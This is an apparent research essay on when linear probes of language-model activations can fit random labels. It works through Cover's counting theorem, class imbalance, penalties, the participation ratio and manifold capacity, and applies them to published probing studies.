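Ordinary probes don't get near this bound, because neither logistic regression nor least squares directly minimizes the number of errors. Suppose we fit random labels by least squares without a penalty. If the points are normally distributed and N is larger than d, each fitted value is roughly d/N times the point's own label plus noise with variance (d/N)(1 − d/N), so the probe gets the sign right with probability Φ(√(d/(N − d))). The table compares this accuracy with the bound.

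| Training accuracy on random labels | Points per dimension, best possible hyperplane (upper bound) | Points per dimension, least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 99% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 15.5 | 2.4 |

When d = 4,096, as before, 95% training accuracy on 3,000 examples is no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern, because some hyperplane would fit even random labels perfectly. The probe probably misses the other 5% because of a penalty on large weights or an optimizer that stopped early. With 5,600 examples, plain least squares would still reach 95% on random labels. With 10,000, it would reach only about 80%, so a least-squares probe that scores 95% has found a pattern that random labels lack, although the upper bound doesn't rule out that some other hyperplane could reach 95% on random labels. Above about 14,600 examples, the bound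 makes 95% on random labels practically impossible for any hyperplane.

A training accuracy below 100% has to be compared with the accuracy the same fitting rule achieves on random labels, because Cover's threshold alone isn't enough to interpret it.

### Classes of unequal size

The figure of 2d describes balanced classes, because it assumes labels assigned by fair coin tosses. With 1,000 tosses, each class nearly always has between 450 and 550 members, whereas in a data set for detecting rare events, such as attempts at misuse, perhaps one example in ten is positive.

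Classes of unequal size are easier to separate. Candès and Sur calculated the threshold for normally distributed points and a model with a bias. If the labels are random but 90% of them belong to one class, the threshold is d/N = 0.255, or about 3.9 examples per dimension. They checked this on simulated data sets of 4,000 points, with 50 trials at each setting. No data set was separable when d/N was below 0.24, and all were separable when it was above 0.28.

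Their formula gives about 2.4 examples per dimension for a 75/25 split and about 19 for a 99/1 split. For d = 4,096, a probe could therefore perfectly fit random labels on up to about 16,000 examples with a 90/10 split and almost 80,000 with a 99/1 split.

The bias is responsible for the difference. It can shift the hyperplane until nearly all the points are on the majority's side, and the weights then only have to bring the few minority points across. If the probe has no bias and the points are scattered symmetrically around the origin, every labeling has the same chance of being separable, however lopsided it is, and the threshold stays at 2d. (Activations whose average is far from zero can supply a bias of their own, so leaving out b does not guarantee this.)

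Training accuracy is also harder to interpret here. If 90% of the examples belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class scores 90%, and a probe that scores 95% still makes half as many errors as that classifier. The error table above assumes balanced classes, so it understates the accuracy achievable by chance.

### Real labels are not random

All these thresholds are for random labels, but the labels that researchers use probes to study are not random. The pattern-recognition site 37steps raises this objection from experience. Its author taught Cover's result to hundreds of students over 25 years as a reason to keep the number of features below half the number of examples, but stopped because neural networks and support vector machines kept giving good results in applications that broke the rule. The mathematics was right, but Cover's fraction gives every labeling equal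 weight. In real problems, people choose the classes and measurements with some knowledge of the subject, and similar objects tend to belong to the same class, so most of the 2^N labelings would never come up.

The site makes the same complaint about VC theory, but it is less fair there because VC bounds don't assume that all labelings are equally probable. They are so pessimistic because they hold for any labels, including the worst case.

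This objection to the old rule of thumb seems right to me to the extent that a classifier with high capacity is not necessarily a bad one. A probe with far more weights than examples may predict new examples very well.

 It does not touch the use of the count as a null hypothesis, which is how it bears on probes.

The null hypothesis is that the activations carry no information about the labels. If that were true, the labels would be no easier to fit than coin tosses, and for balanced classes the probability of a perfect fit would be C(N, d)/2^N. We use this probability to judge how surprising a perfect fit would be if the labels were random, without assuming that they are.

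A perfect fit can multiply the odds in favor of a real relationship by at most 2^N/C(N, d), because the probability of a fit cannot exceed 1 even if the relationship is real. For N ≤ d this factor is exactly 1, so the fit provides no evidence of a relationship. With d = 4,096, the factor is 2 at 8,192 examples, about 43 at 8,374, and more than 10^70 at 10,000. Labels that do depend on the activations can remain separable beyond 2d, so a perfect training fit starts to distinguish them from random labels there.

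The null hypothesis's predictions also held for real images with random labels, even though the images themselves are highly structured. Gerace and colleagues passed three standard image sets (handwritten digits, items of clothing, and small photographs) through fixed feature maps, assigned labels at random, and trained linear classifiers with almost no penalty. The training losses were indistinguishable from those for random Gaussian points at the same ratio of N to d. The structure of the images made random labels neither easier nor harder to fit, provided that the data had full rank, meaning that they varied in all d directions. If the data vary in fewer directions, the number of those directions replaces d.

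## Why a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions can always be fitted

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on N = 300 prompts, using activations with d = 4,096 coordinates. If the activations are in general position, then for each of the 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) possible binary labelings, some hyperplane separates the two classes. The researcher could therefore get 100% training accuracy whether the labels separate true statements from false ones, mark the prompts with an even number of letters, or were assigned by coin toss.

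The probability of a perfect fit is therefore 1 whether or not the model encodes truth, so a perfect fit isn't evidence for either hypothesis. Collecting more prompts doesn't help until N is close to 2d, about 8,200 here. If the activations are in general position, an imperfect training score on 300 examples isn't evidence against encoding either, because the errors must come from the fitting rule.

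### Solving for the labels

With so few examples we don't need the counting theorem, because we can write down a separating hyperplane directly. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the N activations, and let y be the list of labels, each +1 or −1. If a weight vector w satisfies

Xw = y,

then every activation's score equals its label, as in a least-squares fit with zero error. If the activations are linearly independent, there is a solution for every y.

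No activation is a weighted sum of the others, so each one has a component that the others lack. For each activation xᵢ, we can therefore find a vector uᵢ whose dot product is 1 with xᵢ and 0 with every other activation. The weight vector y₁u₁ + … + y_N u_N then gives each xᵢ a score equal to its label yᵢ. Flipping one label changes the sign of one term and doesn't change the other activations' scores, so the probe works as a lookup table with one entry per training example.

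There are many other solutions. We can add any vector v with Xv = 0 without changing a single training score, and these vectors fill a space of d − N = 3,796 dimensions. The shortest solution is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Here XXᵀ is the N-by-N matrix of dot products between the activations, which has an inverse when the activations are linearly independent. Multiplying the formula by X gives Xw = y, as required. The formula also makes w a weighted sum of activations, so w is perpendicular to every v with Xv = 0. By Pythagoras, adding any such nonzero v makes w longer.

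For example, take two activations in three dimensions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If their labels are +1 and −1, the formula gives w = (1, −1, 0). If both labels are +1, it gives w = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to either w leaves the scores unchanged.

Having many coordinates doesn't guarantee a fit unless the points spread out across them. Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, remarks that the exclusive-or pattern, which no line can separate in the plane, is trivial in two thousand dimensions. That is right only if the extra coordinates move the four corners of the square out of a common plane. If we pad each corner with 1,998 zeros, the corners stay in one plane and the pattern still can't be separated.

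The shortest solution also comes close to the widest margin that Gardner's formula allows for random labels. Suppose the activations are isotropic Gaussian, meaning that every coordinate is an independent standard normal variable. The squared length of the shortest solution is then about N/(d − N), or 0.079 in our example. Each activation lies 1/|w| from the hyperplane, or about 3.6, which matches Gardner's value at this ratio of N to d. (Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and w may then have to be far longer.)

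### Logistic regression on separable data

Few researchers solve these equations. Most use logistic regression, which minimizes the average over the training examples of

log(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)).

For the exact solution above, yᵢ w·xᵢ is 1 for every example, and the average loss is 0.313. If we multiply w by 5, the loss falls to 0.0067, and if we multiply it by 10, to 0.000045. The loss keeps falling as w grows, so separable data have no finite optimum. Candès and Sur credit Albert and Anderson with the exact condition, which is that a finite optimum exists only if every hyperplane has at least one example strictly on the wrong side. A hyperplane that passes through some of the examples and misclassifies none is enough to rule out a finite optimum.

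The weights the researcher gets depend on the optimizer. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small changes to the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, under this method, the direction of the weights converges to that of the hyperplane with the widest margin, even as the weights grow without limit. Convergence is very slow. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to large step sizes and gives an error in the direction that shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the error means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million.

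In practice the researcher stops training much earlier, so the length of the weights, and with it the confidence of the probe's predictions, depends largely on when she stops. The same is true for random labels that are separable, because they also have a widest-margin hyperplane. Statisticians have developed corrections for unpenalized logistic regression with many dimensions, but *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that they don't apply when no finite optimum exists.

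The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)|w|² to the average loss. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a probe that uses this penalty, with λ chosen by accuracy on validation examples. The paper's theoretical appendix includes an argument that the penalized weights stay finite. At w = 0 the average loss is log 2, about 0.69, and the penalty is zero. The total at the best w is no higher, so the penalty there is at most log 2 and the length of w is at most √(2 log 2/λ), or about 12 for λ = 0.01.

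The penalty makes the solution finite and unique, but it doesn't prevent the probe from fitting random labels. With a very small λ, the weights point almost exactly in the widest-margin direction, which separates the training set. With a very large λ, the weights stay close to zero, every example contributes equally to them, and w is approximately the average of the yᵢxᵢ divided by 2λ. If the classes are balanced, this is the direction from the mean of the negative class to the mean of the positive class. So the most heavily penalized probe just compares two averages, and even that fits random labels when d is much larger than N.

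### The difference of class means

A researcher can also fit a probe by setting w to the difference of class means, which is the average activation in one class minus the average in the other. This calculation does not use the probe's errors, so it cannot adjust the hyperplane to avoid them.

Suppose we assign balanced labels at random to isotropic Gaussian activations. The weight vector is then proportional to the sum of all the yᵢxᵢ. If we multiply the score of one activation xⱼ by its label, we get, up to that constant of proportionality,

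|xⱼ|² + the sum over i ≠ j of yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ).

The first term comes from xⱼ's own contribution to the class mean. It always has the right sign and is close to d. The other N − 1 terms are as likely to be positive as negative. Each has variance d, so their sum has a standard deviation of about √(Nd). The score therefore has the right sign with a probability of about

Φ(d/√(Nd)) = Φ(√(d/N)).

For N = 300 and d = 4,096, √(d/N) is 3.7 and the expected training accuracy is 99.99%. This amounts to about 0.03 errors in 300 examples, so the rule fits roughly 97% of random labelings without a mistake. Expected training accuracy falls to 98% at 1,000 examples, 84% at 4,096 and 76% at 8,192. A new example did not contribute to w, so if the labels are random, the probe's accuracy on new examples is 50%, whatever its training accuracy.

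The same self-influence matters when researchers check whether a probe's direction is stable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the examples, retrained, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions (1 if parallel, 0 if perpendicular). Across 18 combinations of model and data set, the median was 0.90 for their ridge probe and 0.99 for the difference of class means. Any two of the reduced training sets share about 80% of their examples, so even with random labels on isotropic data, the difference of means would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

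### How often real training sets are separable

Gao and colleagues also tested directly whether real training sets are separable. They used six data sets and 28 layers, which makes 168 pairs. For each pair they standardized the coordinates and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide margin, with three settings that put little restraint on the weights. They counted the pair as separable if any of the three made no training errors. (Standardizing only shifts and rescales the coordinates, so it doesn't affect separability.)

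By this test, 152 of the 168 training sets (90%) were separable. The training sets were separable at all 28 layers for sarcastic headlines, at 26 layers each for film reviews (STSA), statements about cities (Cities) and hate speech (HateXplain), at 24 for common-knowledge claims (CommonClaim), and at 22 for counterfactual statements (CounterFact).

The paper warns that the solver often failed to converge, and calls the test a diagnostic signal, not a certificate. That warning matters only for the 16 failures, because a hyperplane with no training errors proves that a set is separable. At least 152 sets are therefore separable, and the other 16 may be too. A linear program, the method Candès and Sur used in their simulations, could determine whether they are.

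To work out which of these results the count alone would predict, we need N and d. The separability table doesn't give the model or the sizes, but we can narrow them down. Two of the models in the study have 28 layers, Gemma-7B-it with d = 3,072 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with d = 3,584. Five of the six data sets also appear in an earlier study of how concepts emerge across layers. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) used 1,496 examples from Cities, 4,000 from CounterFact, 6,000 each from CommonClaim and the sarcasm set, and 6,920 from STSA. Gao and colleagues probably used the same numbers and held out a fifth for testing. Their probe's accuracies on Cities differ by multiples of a third of a percentage point, which is consistent with a test set of 300.

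On these assumptions, the training sets had at most 1,196 examples for Cities and at most 5,536 for STSA, with the other three in between. All five sizes are below 2d for both models. If the activations were in general position, random labels would have been separable in all 140 of these pairs. Separability would be certain for Cities, because N is well below d. For STSA on the smaller model, the chance of failure would be less than 10^−15.

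Cover's count predicts the successes for any labels, so they are no evidence about whether the model represents sentiment or sarcasm. The failures are surprising because a shortage of dimensions cannot explain their pattern. Two are on Cities, which has at least two and a half dimensions per example. Fitting failed most often on CounterFact, at six layers, although that dataset is smaller than STSA, where it failed at two. Either the solver stopped too soon, or the activations at some layers are far from general position.

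The total is also more reliable than the breakdown, because two versions of the paper give identical counts but name two of the data sets differently. One version lists coin flips and HateEval where the other lists sarcasm and HateXplain.

### The sizes of published probes

The table gives the ratio of examples to dimensions for several probes published in 2026. The rows for Tsatsos and for Goel and colleagues use the smallest model in each study, which gives the highest ratio. The rows for Gao and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the training sizes estimated above.

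| Probe | N | d | N/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Behavior to Mechanism* | 100 | 8,192 | 0.01 |
| Tsatsos | 400 | 3,584 | 0.11 |
| Gao and colleagues, Cities | 1,196 | 4,096 | 0.29 |
| Goel and colleagues | 1,400 | 2,048 | 0.68 |
| Gao and colleagues, STSA | 5,536 | 4,096 | 1.35 |

Goel and colleagues' 1,400 chains include the ones they held out, so N/d was even lower in training. N exceeds d only in the last row, where it is still well below 2d.

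The ratio of examples to dimensions depends on both the model and the data. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the smallest model that Gao and colleagues tested, has d = 2,048, so the STSA training set has 2.7 examples per dimension. Random labels would almost never be separable at that ratio. A perfect fit would therefore be evidence that the labels depend on the activations, but labels that do depend on them might not be separable either.

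### Labels that depend on the activations

Candès and Sur worked out when the examples would be linearly separable. In their model, each activation x is normally distributed, and its label is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·β)), where β is a fixed vector. The strength of the signal, γ, is the standard deviation of x·β. At γ = 0, each label is equally likely to be positive or negative. As γ grows, the label depends more reliably on which side of the hyperplane x·β = 0 the activation falls.

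They proved that there is a sharp threshold for each γ, which we can understand through the shortfalls from the discussion of margins. The directions perpendicular to β contain no information about the label, so they give each example a signed distance Z that is a standard normal variable. The direction of β adds sV, where s is how heavily the probe relies on that direction and V is the example's position along it, counted as positive if it lies on the side that matches its label. The example has a shortfall if Z + sV is negative. Let h be the average squared shortfall at the best choice of s. The labels are almost always separable if N × h is below d, and almost never if it is above.

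Without a signal, the boost doesn't help and h is ½, which gives Cover's threshold of two examples per dimension. As γ increases, h falls toward zero and the threshold rises without limit. Evaluating their formula numerically gives the following values.

| Signal strength γ | Accuracy of a classifier that knows β | Threshold N/d | Threshold N for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 8,192 |
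| 1 | 67% | 2.3 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 78% | 2.9 | 11,900 |
| 5 | 89% | 5.4 | 22,100 |

Candès and Sur compared the predicted boundary with simulated data for values of γ up to 10 and found that the two agreed very closely. Adding a bias to the probe doesn't move the threshold if the classes are balanced.

Suppose γ = 5 and the researcher has 20,000 examples with d = 4,096. A hyperplane can almost certainly separate them, whereas random labels become inseparable at around 8,200 examples. The perfect fit is therefore overwhelming evidence that the labels depend on the activations, but it exaggerates how closely they do. Even a classifier that uses the true β gets only 89% of the labels right, because the other 11% came out as the less likely class by chance. The separating hyperplane fits those labels too, by using the dimensions that carry no signal.

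A weak signal barely moves the threshold. With γ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the labels are almost certainly not linearly separable, even though they depend on the activations. Failure to separate a training set of more than 2d examples is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent.

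## Real activations are not in general position

Cover's count assumes that every subset of d or fewer activations is linearly independent. Randomly scattered points almost always satisfy this, but a researcher who needs 300 true and false statements may write a template such as "X is in Y" and fill in the blanks. The prompts then differ by only a word or two, and their activations tend to lie close together. Texts on the same subject form looser clusters, and most of the variation in a data set may lie along a few directions.

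None of this breaks the assumption by itself. Two activations can be almost identical and still be linearly independent, and only an exact dependence reduces the count. Exact dependences are easiest to find before a model's first layer, where an activation depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. If every prompt has the same length and ends with a period, the last-token activations there are identical, and no probe can separate them.

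Averaging over tokens can produce a less obvious dependence. Take the statements "Paris is in France", "Tokyo is in Japan", "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France", and suppose that each word is one token. Before the first layer, each statement's average is the sum of four word vectors divided by four. Together, the two true statements contain the same words as the two false ones, so the two pairs of averages have the same sum. Any linear probe therefore gives both pairs the same total score, and it can't score both true statements positive and both false ones negative. If the four points were in general position in thousands of dimensions, all 16 labelings would be separable by Cover's count. Here only 14 are, and the exceptions are the division into true and false and its reverse, as in the exclusive-or pattern. Later layers combine the words nonlinearly, which normally destroys the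 exact equality.

### Bounds on the number of labelings

In July 2026, Häberle and Bölcskei published bounds on the count for points that are not in general position. The bounds use two numbers. The *rank* r is the number of dimensions that the points span. The *Kruskal rank* s is the largest number such that every subset of s points is linearly independent. If s = r and neither is zero, the number of separable labelings is exactly C(N, s). If s is positive but smaller than r, then

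C(N, s) < number of separable labelings < C(N, r).

A weaker version, with ≤ in place of <, has a short proof. For the upper bound, we move the points a tiny distance within the r dimensions they span, so that they are in general position there. A small enough move keeps every separable labeling separable, so the original points have at most C(N, r) separable labelings. For the lower bound, we project the points onto a random s-dimensional subspace. Every s of them remain linearly independent, so the projections have C(N, s) separable labelings. A hyperplane that separates the projections also gives one that separates the original points with the same labeling, so the original points have at least C(N, s). Häberle and Bölcskei use a longer induction on the number of points to show that the inequalities are strict.

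With no bias, the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) span three dimensions, so r = 3. Every two are independent, but the fourth is the sum of the first two, so s = 2. The first three points can take any of eight labelings. In four of these, the first two points have the same label, and the fourth must share it. In the other four, the fourth point can have either label. That makes 4 + 8 = 12 separable labelings, between C(4, 2) = 8 and C(4, 3) = 14. The bounds also hold for the cube mentioned earlier. With a bias, its eight corners have r = 4 and s = 3, because the four corners of a face are dependent, and its 104 separable labelings fall between C(8, 3) = 58 and C(8, 4) = 128.

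For a real training set, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. Suppose a researcher has 300 prompts and has accidentally included one of them twice, while the 299 distinct activations are independent. Then r = 299, but s = 1 because of the repeated point, so the bounds are 2 and 2^300 − 2. The true number is 2^299, since the two copies must have the same label and the labels are otherwise unrestricted. The duplicate halves the number of separable labelings, but the researcher's own labeling is still separable if it gives both copies the same label.

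### The capacity of low-dimensional data

Häberle and Bölcskei also extend the separating capacity to data that fill only part of the space. They define it as the largest N for which at least half of all labelings are separable in almost every sample of N points. To calculate it, they divide the data into components so that any non-negligible part of a component spans as many dimensions as the whole component. The capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans.

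Suppose a data set mixes templated statements, whose activations span 10 dimensions, with free text, whose activations span 1,000. Its capacity is only 20 because the definition has to allow for samples that consist entirely of templated statements. A sample drawn from both parts usually has many more separable labelings, so 20 is a guarantee rather than a typical value.

The spanning dimension of data can be much larger than its *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally. For example, a single number t describes each point on the curve (t, t², t³), but any three points with different nonzero values of t are linearly independent, so the curve spans three dimensions and has a capacity of 6. Similarly, the curve (t, t², ..., tᵈ) has a capacity of 2d. A straight line through the origin also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its capacity is only 2. We therefore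 can't infer a probe's capacity from estimates of the intrinsic dimension of activations, even very low ones.

There is usually no reason to expect an exact linear dependence among a few hundred distinct activations from the middle of a model. A researcher can check by computing the rank of the matrix of activations. If the rank equals the number of activations, N, then all 2^N labelings are separable, even if the activations form clusters. But separability doesn't limit how large the norm of the weight vector may have to be.

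### Where the variance lies

A common measure of effective dimension is the *participation ratio*. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the activations along their principal directions, it is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. It equals d if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if all the variance is in one direction.

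Measured values are often far smaller than d. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports 1.4 for the final layer of GPT-2 small and 1.17 for that of GPT-2 medium. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) reports values around 10 for Ministral 3 8B as it worked through logic problems, and estimates of intrinsic dimension that were also around 10. But all of those activations came from matching points in a fixed answer format, and more varied text might give higher values.

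Larger models don't necessarily spread their variance over more dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the participation ratios of the subspaces it studied did not rise with d. A single layer's contributions may be less concentrated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the vectors one layer adds to the residual stream in Llama cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

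Activations with a participation ratio of 10 can span more than 10 dimensions. The additional directions may each have little variance, but a hyperplane can still use them to separate points, and the model's predictions may also depend on them. When *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* kept only the 32 directions of greatest variance in GPT-2's final layer, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 29.3 to 269.

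### How long the weights must be

The shortest exact solution of Xw = y has squared length

|w|² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

To see what the formula implies, let k₁, k₂, …, k_N be the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and let v₁, v₂, …, v_N be the corresponding eigenvectors of length 1. Then

|w|² = (v₁·y)²/k₁ + (v₂·y)²/k₂ + … + (v_N·y)²/k_N.

Each eigenvector is a pattern across the training examples, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the activations vary in that pattern. If the labels follow a strong pattern, the weight vector can be short. For random labels, each (v_j·y)² averages 1, so the expected squared length is the sum of the 1/k_j, which comes mostly from the weakest patterns.

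Near-duplicates are the simplest case. If two activations lie a distance δ apart and have opposite labels, their scores must differ by 2, so w must have length at least 2/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.1. As δ shrinks to zero, the required length grows without limit, and at zero no probe can separate the points.

We can see the effect of concentrated variance using the same N = 300 and d = 4,096 as before. Suppose the activations are normally distributed with a total variance of 4,096, and ten directions share most of it equally while the other 4,086 share the rest. The table shows the results for balanced random labels and no bias. The third column is for least squares with a ridge penalty, which minimizes half the average squared error plus (λ/2)|w|², with λ = 1. The last column is for the difference of class means.

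| Variance in the ten main directions | Weight length for an exact fit | Training accuracy, ridge with λ = 1 | Training accuracy, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% (all directions equal) | 0.28 | 100% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 0.87 | 100% | 58% |
| 99% | 2.8 | 83% | 57% |
| 99.9% | 8.7 | 60% | 57% |

In the 99% row, the participation ratio is 10.2, close to the value for Ministral. All 2^300 labelings are still separable, but fitting random labels exactly takes weights ten times as long as in the first row. If the labels instead match one of the ten main directions, with one class at +20 and the other at −20, weights of length 0.05 are enough, which is less than a fiftieth of the length required for random labels. The penalty hardly affects this probe, but it prevents a probe trained on random labels from fitting many of its labels.

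The difference of means depends even more strongly on how the variance is spread across directions. The earlier formula for its training accuracy on random labels was Φ(√(d/N)). When the variance is uneven, the signed sum of the activations is largest along the directions with the most variance, and the same calculation gives approximately Φ(√(PR/N)), with the participation ratio PR in place of d.

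Early stopping works much like a ridge penalty. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from w = 0, fits each pattern at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. In the 99% row, the ten strong patterns have eigenvalues about 3,000 times as large as the rest, and these large eigenvalues limit the step size. After 100 steps of a suitable size, the probe has fitted the strong patterns almost completely but the weak ones only 2 or 3% of the way, so a probe stopped there barely uses most of its dimensions.

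A smaller penalty gives less protection. With λ = 0.01 instead of 1, ridge regression fits random labels perfectly in every row of the table. The default penalty for logistic regression in the scikit-learn library corresponds to λ = 1/N, or 0.0033 for 300 examples. Standardizing the activations can also reduce this protection. If the excess variance lies in a few individual coordinates, standardizing evens it out, and fitting random labels then requires shorter weights relative to the scale of the data.

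A strong penalty also makes it harder to detect a real property that lies along a weak direction. The GPT-2 result suggests that such directions can be very important in the model's computation, so a researcher can't discard them as noise.

### Counting clusters instead of points

So far, each activation could be labeled independently of the others. But related texts often share a label, for example when a data set contains two paraphrases of every statement. In *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*, Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) extended Cover's recursion to groups of points whose members must all have the same label. They averaged over random positions for the groups.

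For pairs separated by an angle θ, seen from the origin, the capacity is

2 / (1 + 2θ/π) pairs per dimension.

The coin-toss argument also applies to pairs. A single random label uses up half a dimension on average, while a pair uses up none, one or two dimensions, with an average of ½ + θ/π. The extra θ/π is the probability that a random hyperplane through the origin falls between the two points and has to move. The capacity is therefore close to two pairs per dimension for near-duplicates, which count almost as one point, and one pair per dimension for perpendicular pairs. Rotondo and colleagues compared the large-d formula with their exact recursion and found errors below 1% even in five dimensions.

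Contrast pairs, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", have opposite labels. Reflecting one member of each pair through the origin gives both members the same label and changes the angle between them from θ to 180° − θ. If the original two members are nearly identical, the capacity is only about two thirds of a pair per dimension. The hyperplane has to pass between them, which uses up one dimension per pair, and put the right member on the positive side, which uses up another half.

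For d = 4,096 and pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the capacity is about 12,700 examples if the members of each pair share a label, and about 6,000 if their labels are opposite. Cover's capacity of 8,192 still holds if every example gets its own random label. So even for activations in general position, the right capacity to compare against depends on how the researcher assigned labels within related groups.

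A template can generate many more than two prompts, and we can treat all its possible activations as one extended cluster, or *manifold*. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) studied how many manifolds a hyperplane through the origin can separate when each manifold has one random label. This number divided by d is the *manifold capacity*.

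If the clusters are very small, they behave like points and the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, each cluster extends without limit in D directions. The weight vector must then be perpendicular to all of those directions, or the hyperplane would cut through a cluster. With P clusters, this uses up PD dimensions and leaves d − PD in which to separate P points. The number of separable labelings is C(P, d − PD), and half of all labelings are separable when

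P = 2(d − PD), or P/d = 2/(1 + 2D).

For D = 10 and d = 4,096, this gives 390 clusters, compared with 8,192 points.

Clusters of limited size fall between these extremes. Suppose each cluster is a ball of radius R in D dimensions, with R measured as a fraction of the distance from the origin to the ball's center. For small R and large D, the ball extends about R√D toward the hyperplane, in the units of Gardner's margin κ, so we can estimate the capacity from her formula with κ = R√D. If R = 0.1 and D = 100, then κ = 1, and the capacity for d = 4,096 is about 2,100 clusters. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes the same trade-off between R and D for measured manifolds, whose capacity stays constant as long as R√D does.

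Manifold capacity can be low even when a probe could fit any labels on the sample. The probe only has to classify its training examples, but manifold capacity requires the hyperplane to classify the whole cluster correctly, including prompts the researcher never collected.

### Manifold capacity in language models

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) measured manifold capacity in BERT, an early language model. Each manifold consisted of the activations for one word in different contexts. Capacity fell substantially in later layers, as the activations encoded more of the context.

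Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, used the measure to distinguish what an activation contains from how well a model uses it. They gave text-generating models five labeled examples and asked for the emotion in a new sentence. Accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples, but the capacity at the last token barely changed. They concluded that the classes were already well separated and that the model's output layer was failing to use that separation.

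Chun and colleagues made the most recent measurements. They had Ministral evaluate 256 logical expressions, each with 31 operations to work through in order, and recorded its activations as it wrote out its answers. For each operation, they split the activations into two classes according to whether the correct result was true or false. They then calculated N*, the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed to separate the two classes, and defined the capacity as 2/N*. This calculation doesn't require training a probe.

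Cover's count gives a reference value for this measure. If we project 256 independent, randomly labeled activations onto n random dimensions, the projections are in general position, so half the labelings are separable at n = 128. The capacity for random labels is therefore about 2/128, or 0.016, no matter how unevenly the variance is spread. If each class were instead a single point and the two points were perpendicular, N* would be 1 and the capacity would be 2.

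The capacity for an operation rose sharply just before Ministral wrote its result, then fell back close to the random baseline. It rose again, less strongly, when a later operation needed that result. By contrast, the test accuracy of trained linear probes stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations. Chun and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b solved only 78% of the problems.

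They interpret the gap as a difference between information the model only retains and information that is ready for use. I think at least part of it has a simpler explanation. A random projection mixes all directions, so stronger variation can obscure a label that lies along a weak direction. A trained probe can give that direction a large weight. The gap would then show that the label's signal had become weak relative to the other variation, which may or may not affect later layers.

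### How far 2d overstates the capacity

A capacity of 2d is often about right if we ask only whether a separating hyperplane exists, because the activations may well span all d dimensions. Some researchers first reduce the activations to their k main directions, which lowers the capacity to 2k. With k = 10, the capacity is 20 examples instead of 8,192, and least squares would classify only about 57% of 300 randomly labeled examples correctly.

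A penalized probe on the full activations falls somewhere between these values. Its capacity may be several hundred times smaller than 2d or almost equal to it, depending on the penalty, the scale of the activations and the spread of their variance. A perfect training score may therefore be evidence that the labels are related to the activations, even at a sample size where Cover's count implies that a perfect score would be expected by chance. In the 99% row of the table, for example, ridge regression with λ = 1 gets only 83% on random labels, so a score of 100% would be very unlikely by chance.

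For very small N, the original conclusion still holds for any rule that can use all the directions and constrains the weights only weakly. When variance is concentrated in a few directions, some labelings require large weights, but a probe can still fit every labeling as long as the N activations are linearly independent. With 300 prompts, 4,096 dimensions and a weak penalty, a probe can therefore fit random labels perfectly even when ten directions hold 99.9% of the variance.

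## What the training labels leave open about a new example

Many hyperplanes fit the labels of 300 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, and they can classify activations outside the training set differently. Cover's 1964 report contains a second, much less well-known counting result about how often this happens.

### Ambiguous activations

Given a separable set of training labels, a new activation x is *ambiguous* if some probes that fit those labels classify x as positive and others classify it as negative. Otherwise, every probe that fits the labels gives x the same class.

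The proof of the counting theorem already contains the number we need. As Cover showed, x can take either label exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through x, and this is true for C(N, d − 1) of the C(N, d) separable labelings. If all separable labelings are equally likely, x is therefore ambiguous with probability

C(N, d − 1)/C(N, d).

Adding a bias raises both dimensions by one. In the earlier example with lines through the origin, the fourth point D could take either label in two of the six separable labelings of A, B and C, so the probability that its label was ambiguous was one third.

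If N < d, both counts are 2^N and the probability is 1. For larger N, the sum of binomial coefficients in C(N, d − 1) is the sum in C(N, d) without its last term. When N is below 2d, the largest coefficients come before that term, so in high dimensions leaving it out hardly changes the sum. At N = 2d, the probability is still 98% for d = 4,096.

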